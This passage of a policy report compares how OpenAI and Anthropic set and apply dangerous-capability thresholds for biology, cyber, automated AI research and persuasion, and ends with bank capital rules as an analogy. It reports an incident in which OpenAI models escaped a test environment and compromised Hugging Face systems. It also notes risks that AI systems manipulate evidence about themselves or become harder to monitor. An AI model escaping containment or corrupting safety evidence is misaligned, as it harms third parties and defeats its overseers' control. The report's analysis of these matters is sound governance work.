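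- how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble (best score 0.528, threshold 0.600);
- how mutations would change a human protein's function (0.40, threshold 0.60);
- which bat coronaviruses would enter which mammals' cells (0.45, threshold 0.75);
- how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve (12.58, threshold 9.40, where lower is better).

Astra missed all four thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

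The scores support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. OpenAI describes three of these thresholds as difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also concedes that test results are a lower bound on what a model can do. Even within biology, OpenAI applied a more lenient standard of evidence to the worse harm. It treated uncertain evidence as a reason for safeguards at the High threshold, but accepted low scores on stand-in tasks as enough to withhold the Critical classification.

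### Cyber: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evaluations and expert judgement, but it gives no scores and does not specify what result would have ruled the capability out.

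OpenAI acted on this incomplete evidence. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. An official could infer from the announcement that OpenAI was worried enough to disrupt its own work, but not how likely it thought the capability was.

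By 1 September the wording had changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI's experts had asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and had supervised it without offering ideas. Astra needed 29 hours to break a version of the browser that lacked some protections and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, according to the system card. It broke the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI put less weight on Astra's perfect score in ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra found two zero-days while solving it.

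Other evidence was less clear. In an internal OpenAI test, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, nearly all of them open to zero-days, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one. But the targets resembled a first layer of defence that OpenAI backs up with others. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 tasks involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks. Since OpenAI never defined "many" or "hardened" numerically, ruling the capability in also required judgement. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

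In cyber, the finding went from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed capability within a month, because a working attack is direct evidence that a model can carry one out. Biology has no equivalent test, since nobody will release a pathogen to see whether a model's advice works. A company that cannot rule out a cyber capability may therefore have an answer within weeks, but it may never get better evidence about a biological one.

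### AI research: low risk, with less confidence

Anthropic reached the opposite result for automated AI research, which is dangerous mainly because it could speed up the development of every other dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. A similar difficulty in biology had led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards, but this time it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

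The company's first Risk Report, also from February, rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the Risk Report did not adequately support this rating.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk as low and again found that no model met the threshold. According to Webull, an investment news feed, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration and did not intend to release its strongest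 internal model, but was not slowing development broadly.

The definition of the threshold explains much of this outcome. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses it if Anthropic determines that the model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. For the acceleration test, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration. The policy is precautionary about the cause, which need only be plausible, but not about the doubling, so the threshold stays uncrossed if the evidence for doubling is inconclusive.

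METR's later work shows how much depends on that default. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI research inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold were a doubling of research speed, this estimate could not establish whether it had been crossed. Anthropic instead measures the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and it warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double that rate. Mowshowitz still rejects the company's November decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold. The objection is reasonable if a near miss on an uncertain measure should trigger precautions, as it did for Claude Opus 4.

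### The four decisions compared

| | Main evidence | What would have ruled it out | If inconclusive | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology (May 2025) | 2.53-fold improvement in a planning trial | A convincing case that the model was far from the threshold; 2.8-fold or less was a guide | Safeguards apply | Release under ASL-3 |
| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025) | Tests of expert knowledge; no definitive evidence of help to novices | No fixed combination of test results | Safeguards apply | Release with High safeguards |
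| Astra, cyber (August 2026) | Preliminary tests and expert judgement; no published scores | Not stated | Safeguards apply | Some internal work paused; Critical confirmed in September |
| Anthropic's models, AI research (August 2026) | Saturating tests; research less than twice as fast, by the company's estimate | Progress below double the normal rate, and no model able to replace the research staff | Threshold stays uncrossed | Risk rated low; development continued |

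The three decisions that went against the model applied the same default, but with different levels of confidence. Anthropic had measured an improvement with a wide margin of error. OpenAI had scores on biology knowledge tests, but it published no numbers with its August statement on cyber. The phrase "cannot rule out" is useful for showing which way the company leaned, but it doesn't show how likely the danger was.

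Risk ratings have the same weakness. According to a blog analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low, with less conviction than before, and the risk from help with new biological or chemical weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It had also raised its rating for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. An official who saw only these three ratings would think the risks were equally well understood. Cyber had no rating, although it accounted for more of the report's changes than any other subject.

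These cases weaken the legibility argument for a uniform confidence level. A required figure like 95% would make the ratings comparable only if companies could calculate their confidence in each domain, and Anthropic's own account of its AI research tests suggests that it cannot in that domain. Much of the missing information is simpler: which result would have cleared the model, and who loses if the result is unclear.

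### Why Anthropic loosened its thresholds

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that approach. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not.

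Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". The competition argument concerns what a company should do once it has found a danger. It gives no reason to accept weaker evidence that the danger is absent.

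Anthropic's other reason does concern evidence. It wrote that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. In October 2024 it had already replaced fixed tests with the affirmative case, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too conservative. By 2026 it also considered fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and preferred to describe the argument a developer should make. It acknowledged the drawback that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

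The history of the AI research threshold supports Anthropic's claim about measurement. In February 2026 the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledges in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But each revision also changed what counted as evidence while the company's models were approaching the threshold, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic made the changes to correct the definition or because they suited the company.

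### What the current policy asks in each domain

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each of four thresholds. The phrase is the same every time, but the argument required is not:

- For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.
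- For new chemical and biological weapons, similar measures should meet "a higher standard", so that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or misuse a stolen model.
- For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, the argument may at first be relatively simple and rely mainly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need monitoring and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive.
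- For automated research, analyses of threats from the AI itself should follow "very high evidentiary standards", partly because AI systems may have produced or manipulated the evidence.

This is in effect a graded standard. It becomes stricter as the likely attacker's abilities, the size of the possible harm and the chance that the evidence is corrupt increase. The cost formula takes the probability of danger as given, so it doesn't account for corrupt evidence, but that risk justifies a stricter standard for automated research even if the harm were no worse than in biology. But the grading appears only in the recommendations for the industry, so Anthropic has not bound itself to it. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, and for new ones, to extend protections of that strength to more uses. For automated research, it promises security projects,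 comprehensive logs of its AI development, alignment tests and external review of its Risk Reports.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber, yet the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary, notes that this was a separate judgement that the policy did not require. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August Risk Report, calls the omission of cyber odd but accepts that cyberattacks alone might not be catastrophic enough to qualify. The same capability falls under OpenAI's highest threshold but under none of Anthropic's, and applying one standard of proof to listed risks would not change that.

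### Precision within the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against the same 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capability at which it would stop development.

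The study shows that outsiders can apply a uniform procedure to very different documents. But its overall scores rank companies rather than risk domains, so a company with precise biology thresholds and vague cyber ones could score the same as one with the reverse.

The companies' documents show that precision varies by domain. OpenAI's High threshold in biology comes with tests and percentages, while its Critical threshold in cyber depends on the word "many". Anthropic's most exact definition is for AI research, where the threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. If normal progress were a ninefold gain in a year, counting both computing power and efficiency, double the rate would be an 81-fold gain. Anthropic finds this threshold the hardest to apply, since nobody knows how fast progress would have been without AI. Its threshold for new biological weapons is the ability to substitute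 for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In the exercise behind the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that level, no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher score would have crossed the threshold.

### If nothing can be ruled out

A critic could argue that a "cannot rule out" trigger will soon apply to every advanced model in every domain. It would then no longer distinguish between models, and a company could issue the same warning with each release until nobody paid attention.

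The arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, and 90% of safe models pass the test. To bring the probability of danger down to 1% after a pass, the test must catch about 96% of dangerous models. If models improve and the initial chance rises to 50%, the test must catch about 99%. At that same initial chance, a standard that accepted a 33% probability of danger after a pass would require the test to catch only 55%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that as models improve, strict standards become unattainable long before lenient ones. A uniform strict standard would therefore spread the problem from biology to domains where a looser standard could still separate dangerous models from safe ones.

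Recent decisions show that developers can still rule out a risk in some cases. In June, Anthropic (2026) cleared Claude Sonnet 5 on automated research because it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic also cleared Claude Opus 5, judging it comparable to Mythos 5 and not close to replacing the company's researchers. OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement, partly because it solved only 78% of a set of real research bugs. Comparing a model with a stronger one takes little work and is often sound, but it can mislead if the judgement about the stronger model is wrong. The Code's exemption for similarly safe models has the same weakness.

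The objection is strongest at the top of a scale. OpenAI has no cyber threshold above Critical, so the classification cannot separate Astra from any more dangerous successor. The decision then depends on safeguards, which are judged on a different kind of evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that its safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimised the risk. A standard of proof that covered only capabilities would not apply to that conclusion, even though public safety depends on it at this level.

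### Disclosing the judgements without fixing the standard

Martino Lena uses OpenAI's treatment of refusals to argue for a different kind of uniformity. The system card discloses the rule on refusals but presents it alongside technical details, without identifying it as a choice about which error to prefer. Martino Lena also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and considers this a judgement that better science alone could not settle.

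Under the proposal, the EU AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Companies would record each decision under the relevant point, with the principle behind it. The Office could then see which companies were consistent outliers and challenge their reasons.

Applying the list to the four classifications would supply much of the information that "cannot rule out" omits. Companies would have to disclose what result would have cleared the model, how they treated refusals and which way an unclear result counted. Officials could then see that Anthropic defaulted to safeguards in biology and to no further safeguards in AI research, and could ask why. The list does not require equal confidence across domains. Some of the choices are less a matter of values than Martino Lena suggests,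 because their effects can be calculated. A company could report its scores under each treatment of refusals, as OpenAI partly does, and show whether the choice changed the classification.

Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its AI research threshold, which supports this view, but the case is weaker in biology, where a regulator could adopt expert scores like those OpenAI already uses. Requiring only disclosure would also let a company openly choose a lenient standard for a catastrophic risk. The AI Office could object only if that choice broke a rule, and the closest rule it has is the Code's requirement of an "appropriate" safety margin.

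## OpenAI's treatment of persuasion and manipulation, 2023 to 2026

Supporters of a single standard expect it to stop developers from moving a risk to wherever the requirements are weakest. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion tests that expectation, because the company has moved the risk twice. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe in 2023, removed it from its safety framework in 2025, and listed it again as "harmful manipulation" in 2026, after the EU's Code had required signatories to assess that risk.

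### Four levels in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. Each had four risk levels. For persuasion, the levels compared a model's output with what people can already produce:

- low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article;
- medium: about as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a typical person;
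- high: as effective as a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define, though it expected such a model to affect elections dramatically;
- critical: able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human effort, and that a model could supply it at almost no cost. OpenAI's persuasion category also covered tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

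The same rules applied in all four categories. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. A high score for persuasion would have blocked a release, just as a high score for biological weapons would have. But OpenAI called the levels speculative and did not say how sure it had to be that a model fell below a given level.

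### Removed in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April of that year, no longer tracked persuasion. To be tracked, a risk now had to meet five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
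- net new: nobody could cause the harm in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it from following.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It pointed to its definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems need systemic or societal solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

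None of these measures has a capability threshold. From April 2025, no persuasion test result, however strong, could block a release under the framework. OpenAI no longer had to prove anything about persuasion, so the change removed the standard of proof rather than lowering it.

### Listed again in 2026

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the document shows how its practices match the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework covers all four risks on the Code's list and describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.

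The framework has a table of three tiers for each of the other three risks, but only a paragraph on manipulation. In it, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the area is so new, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI already estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three risks, but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

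Measure 4.1 of the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI has published only a summary of the framework it keeps under the Code, so it may have unpublished manipulation tiers. If it has none, it appears to fall short of the measure. The newness of the area does not fully explain why the summary lacks these tiers, because OpenAI published its loss-of-control tiers even though it calls all of them exploratory except those for self-improvement.

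| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Four levels | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical | Four levels | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Four levels, as part of CBRN | No thresholds | Part of CBRN, but the tiers mainly describe biological and chemical threats |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Four levels | Not covered | Listed, with no published tiers |
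| Autonomy or loss of control | Four levels | Two thresholds for self-improvement, none for the rest | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

### What persuasion experiments can measure

One possible explanation for this history is that nobody could measure persuasion well enough to set a threshold. Several large experiments now make it possible to test that explanation.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The average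 version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

In the same experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made models about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. When the researchers added a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, a small open model that can run on a laptop matched the less persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions. Computing power, which the AI Act uses to decide which models carry systemic risk, is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a model is.

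Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions, which participants signed with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But across 15 combinations of model and method, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (0.05). Telling models to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. An evaluator who measured only opinions could easily misjudge which model is more dangerous.

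A third project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, using six models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. After the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. In a test with real money, a conversation with AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraising canvassers.

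On OpenAI's 2023 scale, "medium" meant as persuasive as a conversation with a typical person, and these results put models clearly past that level in text. It is impossible to judge whether they have reached "high", which meant as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", because nobody has measured how persuasive such an agent is. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to define that term, or show that its safeguards brought its models back to medium, before releasing them.

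The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. All the participants had agreed to take part in paid research, and few voters would choose to spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

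Opinions about well-known candidates may be harder to move. Scientific American describes a separate experiment, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,000 US adults talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Preferences moved by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot.

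### Measurement, severity or convenience

The experiments weaken poor measurement as an explanation but don't rule it out. OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a nine-minute conversation does not show whether a model could swing an election. Reaching voters is a separate problem. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that AI can produce propaganda at scale, but that political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms.

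Tests of biological risk also don't measure the harm itself, yet OpenAI sets thresholds for that risk. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 measured only written plans, with wide margins of error. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. For persuasion, by comparison, the 95% confidence interval for AI's lead over ordinary people is 6.7 to 9.7 points. If developers can use indirect tests to set thresholds in biology, the fact that persuasion tests are indirect is not enough reason to exclude manipulation.

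Severity better distinguishes biological risk from persuasion. A biological attack could kill thousands of people, so it makes sense to act on weak evidence. OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, none of which obviously measures the harm of a distorted election. The effects of persuasion also fade, which gives OpenAI some support, since an average shift that shrinks to two points is hardly irremediable. But a campaign can time its messages for just before a vote, and the result stands even if voters later change their minds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it still counts only deaths and money.

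Convenience could also explain some of OpenAI's decisions. Removing the persuasion category freed the company from a rule that could have blocked releases, in a domain where models were becoming more capable. In 2026 it published exploratory tiers for loss of control but none for manipulation. Other changes from April 2025 are harder to explain this way. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own tracked category, although that risk arises from the company's own research. It also removed the thresholds for nuclear weapons, which brought it no obvious commercial benefit.

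One of OpenAI's critics also accepted the decision to remove persuasion from the framework. The 2025 blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and faults the new framework for not specifying how much assurance its safeguards must provide. Yet it says that removing persuasion seems right. It expresses some concern about models that manipulate or deceive, but less about models that change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

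The public record doesn't establish why OpenAI removed persuasion, but a regulator doesn't need to know. A rule could require any developer that removes a risk domain to state which criterion the risk fails and what evidence would bring it back. OpenAI stated neither for persuasion. If it had cited severity, outsiders could have challenged its choice of units, while if it had cited measurement, the following year's experiments would have been a reason to reconsider.

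### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on a severe scale. The definition contains no number, so "substantially" leaves as much to judgement as "many" does in OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But with a threshold in place, a bad test result can count against a model.

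Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no such threshold. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to include. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has committed to the Code, so it must give the AI Office measurable tiers for manipulation regardless of what its own policy covers.

A developer can be 95% sure that a model falls below a threshold only if there is a threshold. The voluntary frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic set none for persuasion and manipulation, so a uniform confidence level would have nothing to apply to.

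### Three kinds of reclassification

A developer can reclassify a risk by dropping the domain, moving it to a category without thresholds, or redrawing its boundary. OpenAI did all three in its 2025 revision.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a domain and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new group called Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. It thought nuclear risks were probably much more severe than persuasion, but explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that it could not fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI gave the lack of usable evidence more weight than severity, which is the reverse of what the cost formula recommends. The change may still have been sensible if governments can assess the risk and OpenAI cannot.

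OpenAI split model autonomy into self-improvement, which kept thresholds, and several abilities that became Research Categories, including self-replication and acting for long periods without direction. Parts of the old persuasion category also survived within Research Categories. Social engineering now appears under long-range autonomy, and deception under the ability to undermine safeguards.

Changing a threshold can also make a rule stricter. In 2023, one way for a model to receive a critical cyber rating was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only in many hardened critical systems. That is easier for a model to achieve, so precautions are triggered sooner.

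A uniform confidence level would remove the advantage of redrawing the boundary between two domains, as long as both have thresholds. It would not help with a domain that a company had dropped or left without thresholds. The Code addresses those cases more directly, with a compulsory list of risks and compulsory risk tiers. The list seems to have worked, since manipulation is back in an OpenAI framework written to meet the Code, while the voluntary Preparedness Framework still does not track it. The tier requirement has not yet led to a public tier for manipulation.

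### One incident, two risks

A classification can be unclear even when everyone is honest. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment during an internal cyber evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

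OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Some US lawmakers saw it as a failure of control. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident two days later when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They had drafted the bill before the disclosure. CSIS treats the incident as both a dangerous capability and a loss of control.

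The cyber offence and loss-of-control labels both fit OpenAI's definitions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists sophisticated attacks under cyber offence and evading a developer's controls under loss of control. OpenAI does not appear to have chosen the cyber label to avoid stricter requirements, because its cyber thresholds are firmer than its loss-of-control tiers. Even so, the cyber label could narrow the response by focusing it on how well the model can attack, rather than on why the model did something its operators had not intended and why they failed to stop it, as a loss-of-control label would.

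The boundary of structured testing could matter more. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to report a loss-of-control scenario only if it occurs outside such testing, and this one began in a test. Lawyers could dispute whether an event that starts in a test and reaches another company's systems still counts as testing, and no standard of proof would resolve that dispute.

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required this report but may not require one in future cases. Because the Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm done, a company doesn't have to settle the underlying risk before it reports.

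Risk assessments could treat mixed events similarly. A company would count a finding that fits two domains as evidence in both and meet the standard of each. The domains could still have different standards, and the stricter one would apply whichever label the company preferred. This works only if both domains have thresholds, which is another reason the compulsory list and tiers matter more than a common confidence level.

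### How much relabelling would justify a single standard

The illustrative example from the start of the report can show when relabelling causes enough loss to justify a uniform cut-off. For one biology decision and one manipulation decision, the total loss was 13.5 with tailored cut-offs and 17.5 with a uniform 1% cut-off.

Now suppose that developers manage to have a share *r* of biology cases judged by manipulation's lenient cut-off of 33%. The model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the lenient cut-off clears it. The expected loss in biology rises from 9.5 to 50, an increase of 40.5. On average, tailored cut-offs then lose

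13.5 + 40.5*r*.

The uniform cut-off still loses 17.5, because changing the label no longer changes the decision. The two standards do equal harm when developers relabel about 10% of biology cases (*r* = 4 ÷ 40.5), and the uniform standard does less harm when they relabel more.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of manipulation decisions to biology decisions. At ten to one, the loss is 49.5 + 40.5*r* under tailored cut-offs and 89.5 under the uniform cut-off, so the break-even share rises to about 99%. At eleven to one, the uniform standard does more harm even if developers relabel every biology case, because its needless restrictions add up regardless of relabelling.

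The calculation assumes that a uniform standard stops every escape. OpenAI's record suggests it would not, because a developer can also drop a domain or leave it without thresholds. If a uniform standard stopped only half of the escapes, the break-even share in the one-to-one case would double to about 20%. The calculation also assumes that nobody catches relabelled cases. An auditor could correct half of them without a uniform standard, which would also double the break-even share.

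The break-even share also depends on how much harm manipulation is assumed to do. If wrongly clearing a manipulative model did 30 units of harm instead of 20, restricting it unnecessarily would matter less by comparison, and the break-even share would fall to about 5%. The persuasion experiments are relevant to the harm estimate, but they measure changes in opinions, signatures and small donations, and nobody has yet converted those into a measure of social harm.

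Pairing biology with manipulation also exaggerates the benefit of a uniform standard, because no developer could plausibly file a virology test under persuasion. Relabelling is easier between neighbouring domains such as cyber offence and loss of control, but the losses from a mistake in each may be more similar. If a false negative in the stricter domain caused a loss of 200 instead of 1,000, each relabelled case would add only 0.5 to the expected loss, and a uniform standard would never prevent more loss than it caused.

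No developer or regulator has published an estimate of *r*, the share of individual cases judged under the wrong category. OpenAI's frameworks record changes to whole categories, and *r* can't be calculated from those. To estimate it, a regulator would need a record of each finding that lists the domain the company filed it under and the other domains it could have fitted.

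## How bank regulators dealt with assets moved between categories

Nobody has measured how often AI developers relabel a risk, but good figures exist for banks. Banks have sorted assets into categories with different requirements since the 1990s, and during the 2008 financial crisis many of them disclosed which assets they had moved and what they gained. Regulators later wrote rules to remove the gain from moving an asset without imposing the same requirements on every asset.

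### The same bond in two books

Capital is bank funding that comes from shareholders and retained profits. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and regulators require more of it for riskier assets. The Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and supervisors that agrees international minimum standards, divides a bank's assets into two groups. The banking book consists mainly of loans the bank intends to hold until they are repaid, so banks hold capital against the risk that borrowers default. The trading book consists of assets the bank intends to sell, so the capital for these assets covers falls in their market price.

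Johnson explained in *A Fundamental Review of Capital Charges Associated with Trading Activities* (2011) that the same product could go in either the trading book or the banking book, depending on what the bank's managers intended to do with it. Until the end of 2011, a bank that used its own model for the trading book had to estimate the ten-day loss it would exceed only 1% of the time and hold at least three times that amount in capital. In the banking book, highly rated government bonds required no capital.

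Suppose a bank owns €100 million of such bonds and €100 million of company loans repackaged as tradable securities. The ten-day losses and the 8% charge below are illustrative.

| Asset | Capital in the trading book | Capital in the banking book |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 3 × €2 million = €6 million | €0 |
| Repackaged loans | 3 × €1 million = €3 million | 8% of €100 million = €8 million |

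A bank would hold €3 million of capital if it put each asset in the category with the lower capital requirement, and €14 million if it put the same assets in the categories with the higher requirement.

One reason for having two books was that most loans have no market price, so valuing them daily would rest on guesswork. Johnson also argues that recording temporary gains and losses on loans could encourage banks to take more risk in booms and less in slumps. But the trading-book models measured credit risk badly. Between 2004 and the end of 2007, the safest class of securities backed by US commercial mortgages paid about 0.85 percentage points more than government bonds, and this gap hardly moved. In 2008 it passed 14 points. A model based on the earlier years would have shown almost no risk, so the capital charge would have been small.

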